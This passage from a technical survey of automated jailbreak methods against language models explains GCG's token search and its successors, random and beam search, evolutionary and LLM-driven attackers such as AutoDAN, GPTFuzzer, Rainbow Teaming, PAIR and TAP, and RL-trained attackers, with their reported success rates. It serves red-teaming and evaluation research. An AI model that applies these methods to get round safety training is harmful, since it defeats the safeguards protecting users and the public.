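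A failed embedding attack would be stronger evidence of safety than a failed token attack if the search were certain to have found the best embeddings. Every token suffix is also a point in embedding space, so the lowest loss over embeddings can't be higher than the lowest loss over tokens. If no embeddings could make the target reply likely, no token suffix of the same length could either. But gradient descent can't guarantee that it has found the best embeddings, because it may stop at a local minimum. The search might also target the wrong reply, since a model can comply without using the chosen opening.

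## How does greedy search over tokens work?

Greedy search works with real tokens throughout, so it avoids rounding. Testing every possible single-token swap would take too many runs of the model, so GCG uses gradients to estimate which swaps are worth testing.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces greedy search over tokens to HotFlip, a 2018 attack that used a gradient to pick the single most promising replacement token. AutoPrompt, from 2020, used gradients to shortlist several tokens, and GCG extended that approach in 2023.

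### One step of GCG

At each position of the suffix, the loss has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. This gradient is a row of $|V|$ numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$g_{iv} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot e(v),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding now at that position and $e(v)$ is the embedding of $v$. If the position holds token $a$, the difference $g_{iv} - g_{ia}$ estimates how much the loss would change if $v$ replaced $a$. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from one embedding to the other.

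The algorithm that Zou and colleagues published repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient at every position, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. With $k = 256$ and 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw a random batch of these swaps, usually 512. Each one changes a single token.
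4. Run the model on each of the 512 new suffixes to get its true loss.
5. Continue from the suffix with the lowest loss.

In the original setting, this loop runs 500 times, for a total of 256,000 evaluations per attack. The fourth operation takes almost all the computation. By the estimate *Claudini* uses, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the computation in a step.

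The fifth operation compares the new suffixes only with one another, so the loss can rise when all of them are worse than the current suffix. Thompson and Sklar (2024) occasionally saw this in their work on *FLRT*, an attack that aims for readable prompts. They prevented it by keeping a buffer of the best suffixes found so far and always continuing from the best one.

AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in that it picks one position first and tests its whole batch of candidate swaps there, whereas GCG spreads the batch over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with the same batch size by trying to make Vicuna output 100 fixed strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25, while PEZ and GBDA succeeded on none. In *Claudini*, AutoPrompt finished with a mean loss of 9.24, about twice GCG's. This is probably because only a few positions have a swap that helps much at any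 given step. AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever it picks one of the others, while GCG tries about 25 swaps at every position.

### The toy problem again

Suppose GCG starts the three-token problem at A, where the embedding is −1, the loss is 1 and the slope of the loss is −2.

| Swap | Change in embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
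| A to C | 1.8 | −3.6 | −0.36 | 3.24 |

With a shortlist of one, GCG tests only B, whose loss is also 1. From B, the predicted change is −4 for going back to A and −0.4 for moving to C, so the search alternates between A and B forever. With a shortlist of two, it tests both B and C and chooses C, whose loss is 0.64.

GCG therefore relies on a relaxation too, because the gradient describes how the loss changes for mixtures very close to the current token. But GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses between them by their true loss. A bad gradient estimate can waste evaluations or keep a good token off the shortlist, but it can't lower the loss measured for a bad suffix.

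### How accurate are token gradients?

In the toy problem, the error equals the square of the distance between the two embeddings. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that in real models the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping to a distant token is a large change. To test this, they ran a search with a one-token suffix and, at every tenth step, compared the gradient's ranking of the 64 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by true loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Adding a distance penalty to the gradient's estimate raised the agreement to 0.285.

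The gradient had already narrowed the whole vocabulary to those 64 tokens, so the test shows that the order within the shortlist means little, but not whether the shortlist is better than a random selection. A one-token suffix also isn't typical of real attacks.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied both questions with the harmless objective of finding text that strongly activates a latent, a direction in a model's internal activity that ideally corresponds to one concept. The helpful swaps from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common among those that the gradient ranked highly. The gradient is therefore much more useful for discarding most of the vocabulary, which is roughly how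 GCG uses it, than for ordering the tokens that remain.

They also drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions. A noticeable share of the helpful candidates ranked near the bottom by gradient, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG would rarely shortlist them, so its gradient introduces bias as well as noise.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that models handle abnormally, points out that large batches make up for much of the noise. The results of Li and colleagues on Llama 2 fit this explanation. With 64 candidates per step, their improved ranking and sampling raised the attack success rate from 58.2% to 66.0%. With 512, the rate rose only from 65.5% to 67.2%. (Their rate averages graded scores from two judges, so it isn't strictly a share of requests.) *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) goes further by replacing the computed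 gradient with a predicted one. The prediction needn't be exact, since the search still uses the true loss to make the final choice.

### Search without gradients

If greedy search succeeds largely because it tests candidates exactly, an attack might not need gradients. The simplest gradient-free attack, random search, changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used it to raise the probability that a reply begins with a word such as "Sure". They needed only the model's output token probabilities. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the attack successful on every request for several models, including Llama 2.

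But they put their suffix inside a hand-written template, which they sometimes adapted to the target. When *Claudini* ran the attack on random targets without the template and other aids, its mean loss was 12.33, nearly three times GCG's. The template evidently matters a lot, although ten random tokens are also much harder to force than one common word.

In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) report that local random search can match gradient-based attacks without such a template. Their method, RAILS, uses a loss that rewards matching the target exactly from its first token onward. It also keeps a history of suffixes to select from, because the suffix with the lowest loss may not be the best jailbreak. In *Claudini*, RAILS had a mean loss of 13.01, slightly worse than plain random search. The type of target may explain this. Once a model has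 produced the start of an ordinary phrase, the rest becomes likely, so matching from the front helps, but it doesn't help in this way when the target is random tokens. A clear advantage of RAILS is that it can attack several models with different vocabularies at once, whereas a token gradient applies to only one vocabulary.

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right. BEAST, a 2024 attack that uses it, keeps a fixed number of partial prompts, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. It did poorly in *Claudini*, with a mean loss of 13.58. On the latents that Cardoso and colleagues studied, however, it did nearly as well as GCG, which got the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 latents. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones, and on a substantial number of latents only one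 of them did well. ADAPT starts with beam search and continues with a mixture of gradient-guided swaps and swaps based on the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of latents and BEAST on 84.0%.

Some of the disagreement between GCG and BEAST must be due to chance, because GCG's results vary between runs. But chance wouldn't explain the trend across layers, so the disagreement is an early sign that two search rules with the same objective can succeed on different targets, at least when the targets are latents instead of refusals.

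These results suggest that gradients help most when nothing else guides the search. Random tokens are the extreme case, because neither a template nor knowledge of what text is plausible helps to produce them. For jailbreaks, by contrast, Thompson and Sklar used a language model instead of gradients to propose the tokens to insert or swap, and succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 56% for GCG. They also changed the objective and allowed longer prompts, so the way of proposing tokens explains only part of the difference.

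### What later versions changed

Most descendants of GCG keep its basic loop and fix one weakness. The table gives mean losses from *Claudini*, where plain GCG scored 4.43.

| Problem | Change | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is noisy from step to step | Average it over recent steps (momentum) | 3.85 |
| One swap per step is slow | Make several swaps at once | 3.88 |
| The ranking favors distant tokens | Rank by direction before distance | 3.26 |
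| Testing candidates is expensive | Screen them with a small model first | 4.10 |
| Some positions aren't worth changing | Use gradients to choose positions | 5.18 |
| Always taking the best swap leads to dead ends | Choose swaps partly at random | 9.95 |

The gains are modest, and the smaller differences may be chance, because results for a single method and model typically varied by 1 to 3 points between targets. Tuning GCG's own settings over 100 trials also lowered its loss to 3.26, the same as the best change in the table.

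The direction-first ranking comes from *TAO-Attack* (2026). GCG's score is a dot product, so it depends on both how well a swap lines up with the gradient and how far the swap goes. A distant token can therefore rank above a closer one that lies in a better direction. In the toy problem, B and C lie in the same direction from A, and B ranks first only because it is farther away.

The distance penalty in *Faster-GCG* addresses the same problem. In the toy problem, a penalty of more than 2 per unit of distance ranks C ahead of B, but it also ranks A, at distance 0, ahead of both, so the search would propose making no change. *Faster-GCG* keeps a record of the suffixes it has tested and never tests one twice. Li and colleagues added the record because about 6% of GCG's evaluations were repeats, but it seems to matter more than one would expect from that figure. Without the record, the other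 two changes (the penalty and a preference for high-ranked tokens) raised the loss on Llama 2 from 0.350 to 0.563, whereas all three together lowered it to 0.268.

Even so, *Faster-GCG* did much worse than plain GCG in *Claudini*. Its penalty has a fixed weight that has to suit the size of the gradients, so a weight chosen for jailbreaks may be wrong for random targets.

The main attempt to reduce the compute used by the fourth operation is to screen candidates with a small model. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a small draft model (GPT-2) ranks all 512 candidates, while the target model evaluates a random sample of them. The more the two models agree on the sample, the fewer of the remaining candidates the target tests. With typical settings and an agreement of 0.5, the target evaluates 64 candidates instead of 512. Zhao and colleagues report that this made GCG 3.5 times faster on Llama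 2 and raised its success rate, judged by refusal phrases, from 69% to 81%. They suggest the added randomness helped.

Li and colleagues got a less favorable result. Using a second model to screen batches of 512 gave a success rate of 56.8% in 12 minutes per attack, while plain GCG with batches of 64 reached 58.2% in 7 minutes. For an evaluator short of computing time, a smaller batch is at least worth trying before adding a second model.

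Choosing positions by gradient comes from *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024). It changes only positions where the current token's gradient entry is positive. This criterion is doubtful because the estimated effect of a swap depends on the difference between the new and current tokens' entries, not on the sign of either. The random choice of swaps comes from *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that strict greediness makes GCG settle on poor suffixes. That explanation is plausible, even though choosing swaps randomly did badly in *Claudini*.

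Restarts can also get the search out of dead ends. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) replaces one long GCG run with many short ones, then selects some of the resulting suffixes and continues from those. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation seen in ordinary text. An evaluator who runs GCG once per request will therefore miss some failures that a second run would find.

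GCG can also discard suffixes that work. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) shows a run on Llama 2 in which many intermediate suffixes jailbroke the model despite having higher losses than others that failed. Saving the intermediate suffixes and testing them on the target takes little compute compared with the search.

Fixes for different problems can be combined. When AI agents in *Claudini* designed attacks on a safety filter, momentum alone reached a loss of 4.19 and direction-first ranking alone reached 4.22. A combination of the two reached 1.84 after some tuning.

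### What the optimized strings look like

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words, because its loss doesn't reward readable text and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. A readable prompt is also hard to reach through single swaps, because changing one word of a sentence often breaks the grammar unless other words change too.

GCG doesn't always produce gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues found that when a GCG prompt activated a latent more strongly than any example from ordinary text, people could nearly always recognize the latent's concept in the prompt. A latent responds to something specific that a successful prompt has to contain, whereas a jailbreak can work in many ways, most of which need no recognizable content.

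Unreadable strings are easy to filter. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, and in tests by Li and colleagues it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 58.2% to 22.8%. Thompson and Sklar warn that converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, so an attack that works in the laboratory may fail when typed into a chat window. They recommend storing the attack as text during the search.

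In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied such strings with harmless targets. They used GCG to find strings with the same effect as ordinary prompts, on 17 open models and a small model trained on children's stories. Then they removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In one example, removing the final full stop changed the predictions by 16.2 on their scale, while removing the next most influential token changed them by 2.8. The most influential token was most often punctuation in models without chat training and a noun in the others. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern, so dependence on a single token isn't specific to optimized strings.

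Earlier studies that Melamed and colleagues review found that many tokens in GCG strings are filler and that the last token matters most. Others found that removing or reordering tokens easily breaks optimized prompts. These findings are consistent only if the prompts break mostly because the changes disturb a few important tokens, some of which work as pairs.

Optimized strings also use rarer tokens than ordinary prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned little about rare tokens, which may give those tokens a stronger effect during the search. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the vocabulary is rare, so a search with no preference for common tokens would pick rare ones anyway. Comparing the optimized strings with randomly drawn tokens would help separate the two explanations.

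The starting point affects the form of the result and the chance of success. In the latent experiments, text written by the model was a better start than random tokens in 62% of cases. When Thompson and Sklar started from a human-written jailbreak, the optimized prompt kept much of its wording. A start that works for one model may not suit another. Li and colleagues tested a GCG descendant that begins with a previously optimized suffix, among other changes. It reached 89.6% on Llama 2, compared with 58.2% for GCG, but did worse than GCG on the other four models.

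The target reply matters just as much. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that the probability of Llama 3 8B beginning its reply with "Here" was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $8 \times 10^{-15}$ for "Sure". The search therefore starts with a first-word loss of 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure", although either word could begin the same harmful answer. If a search fails with "Sure", the reason may be the chosen word more than the model's resistance to attack.

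The target also affects what kind of string the search finds. Thompson and Sklar saw the optimizer put part of the target reply into the prompt, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. This is an easy way to lower the loss, but Llama 2 was particularly likely to go back to refusing after the forced opening.

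## How do evolutionary and LLM-driven attackers search?

GCG changes one token at a time, so it rarely produces readable text. Evolutionary and LLM-driven attackers change whole words, sentences or prompts, usually with a language model doing the rewriting, and most of them need only the target's replies. They differ mainly in what they keep between attempts, which may be a population of prompts, a conversation history, a library of strategies or the weights of a trained attacker.

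### Resampling without learning

Best-of-N tries random variations of a request without using the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. A request that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, compared with only 5% for a request that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. The average success rate over many requests therefore rises quickly at first, then slowly as only the hard requests remain. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that the success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, and that a mixture of easy and hard requests can produce one.

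Best-of-N is therefore the natural baseline for attacks that learn, which should raise the chance of success per attempt as the run goes on.

### Evolving a population of prompts

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate prompts and gives each a score, called its fitness. Selection picks the parents of the next generation, crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation alters a single prompt.

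*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from one handwritten jailbreak prompt that already works in some settings. A language model rewords it many times to create the first population. A prompt's fitness is its negative token-forcing loss, so AutoDAN has the same objective as GCG and also needs the target's token probabilities.

In each generation, AutoDAN keeps the fittest prompts unchanged, so the best loss never rises. It then draws parents for the remaining places, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their fitness. Three prompts with losses of 1, 2 and 3 would have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Some parents swap sentences, so prompts with sentences A1 A2 A3 A4 and B1 B2 B3 B4 might produce A1 B2 B3 A4. Finally, a language model rewords some of the offspring.

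AutoDAN also searches at the level of words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. In the run that Liu and colleagues show, the loss plateaued without this step but kept falling with it. The scores are crude because a useless word can score well just by appearing in good prompts.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. GPTFuzzer keeps a pool of jailbreak templates, each with a slot for the request, and starts with templates that people had posted online. At each step it picks a template, alters it, inserts a request and queries the target. If a judge counts the reply as a success, GPTFuzzer adds the altered template to the pool. Otherwise it discards the template.

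Picking a template means choosing between what has worked and what is still untested. One rule that Yu and colleagues tried picks the template with the highest value of

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, $n$ is the number of times the search has picked it, $N$ is the total number of steps, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that after 100 steps one template has succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts and another has failed in both of its attempts. With $c$ = 0.5 their scores are 0.74 and 0.88, so the neglected template gets another chance. With $c$ = 0.1 the scores are 0.55 and 0.18, and the search stays with the successful one. Yu and colleagues warn that this rule can keep favoring an early success until its descendants dominate the pool. They replaced it with a tree search meant to keep more lines of descent in use.

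The size of a mutation also matters. In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell evolved prompts to draw toxic replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing a few words gave the best balance between gains and reliability, while rewriting the whole prompt led to more refusals.

### How the seeds limit the search

For AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues recommend staying close to the original prompt, since it is known to work. This makes the search efficient, but it mostly explores variations on one idea. For GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues left out templates written for one particular question and condensed multi-turn templates into a single turn. GPTFuzzer therefore can't find a failure that takes several turns to produce.

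GPTFuzzer reached success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when its seed templates had failed on their own, but the prompts it finds are still variations of those templates. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attacks and grouped AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer with Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which also starts from a hand-written template. Attacks in this group usually succeeded against undefended models, but even lightweight defenses stopped them completely. Chu and colleagues attribute this to similar patterns in the prompts these attacks produce.

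A population can also lose the variety it started with. Early versions of ToxSearch had a fixed population size and quickly converged on a single topic, without finding toxic replies. Shelar and Desell replaced the fixed size with a threshold relative to the best score so far. With their default setting, every prompt that scores at least 70% of the best score counts as elite, however many there are, so near-duplicates can't displace a decent prompt on another topic.

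*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the population into species of similar prompts, because selecting by a single harmfulness score can keep favoring the same family of attacks. It forms the species from the text of the prompts, without predefined categories.

### Keeping the best prompt in each cell of a grid

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for one combination, such as fraud and role play.

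At each step, the search draws a parent prompt from anywhere in the grid and chooses a destination cell, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the parent, the search drops it. Otherwise, the target answers it, and a judge compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. Comparing pairs allows the judge to choose between two prompts that would both get the top score on a fixed scale.

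Moving prompts between cells lets the search use a successful prompt from one area as the starting point for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this in a harmless setting by searching for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong. The search filled 97% of the grid and reached a mean fitness of 0.91 when it reused earlier questions, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it wrote every question from scratch.

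After 2,000 steps against either Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies. This rate isn't comparable with the usual ASR, because the attack generates its own requests and can end up with easy ones within each category. When the researchers fixed 100 requests in advance and generated 1,000 prompts for them, the attack succeeded on 41 of the requests according to one judge and 7 according to another.

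A grid can also be full but lack variety. Without the similarity filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, a measure of how much text the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had copied a few strong prompts across cells. The cell labels wouldn't reveal this, because each one records the style that the rewriting model was asked to produce, and no classifier checks whether the prompt has that style.

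The grid also determines which discoveries survive. If a prompt succeeds through a trick that the grid has no separate style for, a slightly better prompt that uses a familiar trick can displace it. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a grid of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and notes that coverage of those 25 combinations is weak evidence about other possible failures.

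### Propose, observe, revise

PAIR uses a language model as the attacker and needs no seed prompts or grid. The attacker receives the request and a description of its task, then writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge rates the reply. The prompt, reply and rating go into the attacker's context, and the attacker writes a revised prompt. Its weights never change, so everything it learns during the attack is in its context.

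TAP turns this single line of revisions into a tree. It writes several revisions of each promising prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to succeed before they use a query to the target. TAP sends the rest to the target and branches again from the best of them. If it keeps ten prompts and writes four revisions of each, it has 40 candidates for the next round. Keeping several branches protects TAP from a bad early idea, which in PAIR can shape all the later revisions in a stream.

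PAIR's judge evidently helps to pick the best prompt but does little to improve the prompts the attacker writes. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge inside the loop. The success rate hardly changed when they counted a request as broken if any of 25 prompts worked. When they used only the prompt that the judge ranked highest, better judges gave better results. The attacker may be learning from the target's replies, or it may succeed largely because it writes many different drafts. Running PAIR without any history would help to tell which.

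People also influence PAIR and TAP, because the attacker's instructions usually contain example strategies that people chose. Panfilov and colleagues note that some tricks that people discovered, such as splitting a request into parts, don't arise naturally in automated attacks.

Optimizers designed to improve prompts for ordinary tasks can also be used to search for jailbreaks. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) set three of them to maximize a danger score assigned by GPT-5.1. The average score of Qwen 3 8B's replies rose from 0.09 to 0.79, though some of that rise may come from replies that GPT-5.1 overrated.

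PAIR carries nothing over from one request to the next, whereas a human red-teamer who finds a trick will try it again. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack largely unrelated to AutoDAN despite the name, builds a library of strategies from its own attempts and uses it on new requests. Its success rate on the fiftieth request may therefore reflect what it learned from the first 49, so two evaluations of the same model can differ because they used different requests or a different order. A larger library doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and Panfilov and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which TAP did better than AutoDAN-Turbo.

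### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning stores what the attacker learns in its weights. A common method is GRPO, short for group-relative policy optimization. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one request, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then uses the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a prompt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

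If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the attacker. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from that request.

*Jailbreak-R1*, by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), trains its attacker in three stages to deal with the shortage of early successes. The attacker first imitates about 2,000 examples. It then learns to write varied, on-topic prompts, with no reward for successful attacks. In the last stage, it attacks weakened copies of the target, beginning with the weakest. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, its attack success rate was 65.5%, compared with 39.0% for TAP and 31.5% for PAIR.

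Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker generates attacks quickly. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.05 seconds per attack for its trained attacker and 3.6 seconds for AutoDAN-Turbo, which has to call other models for each attack.

### Why rewarding only success narrows the search

An attacker that maximizes its average reward should use only its most successful prompt, even though others may expose separate weaknesses. Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Using them equally often gives an average of 55%, while always using the better one gives 60%. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes this collapse onto a single prompt and instead trains its attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their rewards. In the example, it would use the two prompts 55% and 45% of the time, for an average success rate of 55.5%.

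Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety an LLM attacker loses in practice. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and rewarded it only for success. Tava also trained Phi-4-mini to refuse the attacks that had worked. To measure variety, Tava converted each prompt into an embedding, a row of numbers representing the whole text, and averaged the distances between the embeddings of prompts written for the same request.

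After 24 updates, the three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's spread. Meanwhile, the share of test requests that the first attempt broke rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Prompts that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

One run ended with a fairly even mix of strategies but lost just as much spread, so the narrowing also happened within strategies. Longer prompts explain part of the loss, since they tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length raised the share of spread retained to 68–72%. The runs used the same 26 test requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the runs' close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

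*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) froze the target in one run to test whether attackers lose diversity because a changing target blocks one attack after another. Diversity fell sooner with the frozen target. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its original diversity, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Retraining the target seems to have delayed the loss of diversity without preventing it, although each condition had only one run.

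The records suggest instead that the reward was the cause. In each of 72 updates from the earlier runs, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set of prompts for the same requests. New prompts that resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. Each update therefore favored a narrower group of prompts, and the next generation started from that group.

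The attacker largely abandoned prompts that still worked, which is worrying for an evaluator. In the run where both models learned, 83% to 88% of the attacker's prompts eventually began with the same four words. A modest advantage was enough for this opening to take over. Late in training, prompts that used it succeeded 62% of the time, while prompts with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time.

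However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared several trained attackers and found that the more successful ones also tended to have more diverse successes. On average, the untrained model's successes were still slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. These two findings are compatible because comparing finished attackers doesn't show how each one changed during training.

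### Rewarding variety

The simplest remedy is to reward the attacker for prompts that differ from its other prompts, but "differ" is hard to define. In Tava's follow-up experiment, the overlap in three-word phrases between prompts hardly changed while their embeddings converged, so a reward for new phrases could have missed the collapse. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains attackers to plant malicious instructions in material that AI agents read, found that attackers can satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. Its method keeps a dictionary of known strategies, updates it during training and rewards attacks that the dictionary doesn't cover.

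Embeddings have a different weakness in that they mostly reflect a prompt's subject. Song and colleagues found that two prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72 under one embedding model. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. An attacker rewarded for raw distance could therefore get more reward by drifting off topic than by trying a new strategy.

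CoFiBreak, an attack by Song and colleagues, rewards two kinds of diversity. A judge labels the strategies in each turn of a conversation, and the first reward is larger for strategies that are rare in the attacker's current group. A strategy that accounts for half of the group's strategy use contributes $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.7$, while one that accounts for 5% contributes about 3.0. A smaller term favors attacks that commit to a few strategies instead of mixing many. The second reward is for distance between embeddings after information about the request is removed. It discourages the attacker from reusing one persona or layout within a strategy.

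Only attacks above an effectiveness threshold can earn either reward. Song and colleagues tested each part with 30 requests and five attacks per request.

| Version | Success on one attempt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No reward for embedding distance | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

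With so few requests, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The threshold clearly matters, because without it the attacker became more varied mainly by giving up attacks that worked. The weight on diversity also matters. Roughly doubling it cut the share of requests broken within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3%.

Song and colleagues tested whether the variety was real by labeling successful attacks on three commercial models with a separate list of 397 strategies. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, an earlier attacker trained only to succeed. The most common successful strategies also differed between the models. An attacker that converges on the strategies that work best against its training target may therefore miss weaknesses in other models.

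The attackers' results on new targets fit this explanation. Both attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B. On Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak broke 52.8% of requests from the HarmBench test set within ten attempts, and SEMA broke 24.5%. CoFiBreak also broke 71.0% on another test set, AdvBench, but that result is less informative because most of those requests had also been used in training. SEMA did better than CoFiBreak against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench.

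CoFiBreak's list of strategies stays fixed during training, so it has the same limitation as the grid in Rainbow Teaming. An attack that uses an unlisted strategy can earn the distance reward but not the strategy reward. Diversity rewards can also destabilize training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, adding one improved some runs but caused others to collapse, producing very poor attackers.

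### How much depends on the attacking model

Panfilov and colleagues tested how the attacking model affects results across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP (a persuasion attack), and Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. Safety-trained models often refuse to help with attacks, so the researchers first removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models. They gave each attack up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests and took the best result for each pair.

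An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (rank correlation above 0.84). Scores on social-science subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be the reason, though a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion directly.

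More capable targets were generally harder to break, and success fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's. The researchers modeled this with the difference

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target as fractions. For each target they fitted $\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = k\delta + b$. The median line, with $k$ = 1.73 and $b$ = −0.79, gives these predictions:

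| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Individual targets can lie far from this line. Four early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than the models' own scores would suggest, probably because of heavier safety training. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. Its strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, and its targets date from 2025 or earlier. Success rates against the best of those targets were low, but the attackers were weaker models than the targets, and a stronger attacker might do much better.

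The attacking model is therefore part of the search rule, along with the procedure for branching or revising. In this study, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with the same number of queries, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its earlier success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. Similarly, the model that rewrites prompts in Rainbow Teaming or AutoDAN can only propose tricks it is able to write. An evaluation that reports few failures from PAIR needs to name the attacking model, because a weak attacker could produce the same result as a robust target.

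## Which optimizer is strongest on equal terms?

The benchmark of 33 methods in *Claudini* is the fairest comparison so far of search rules for attacks that search over tokens. It doesn't include PAIR or other attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, so the evidence on those comes from studies with looser controls.

### Thirty-three methods on one task

Each method must find a 15-token suffix that makes the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contains only the suffix and the chat formatting. Random targets prevent a method from exploiting the fact that some words usually follow others, as it could with an ordinary phrase.

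Every run has a budget of $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, the researchers use the standard estimates

$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2NL, \qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4NL.$$

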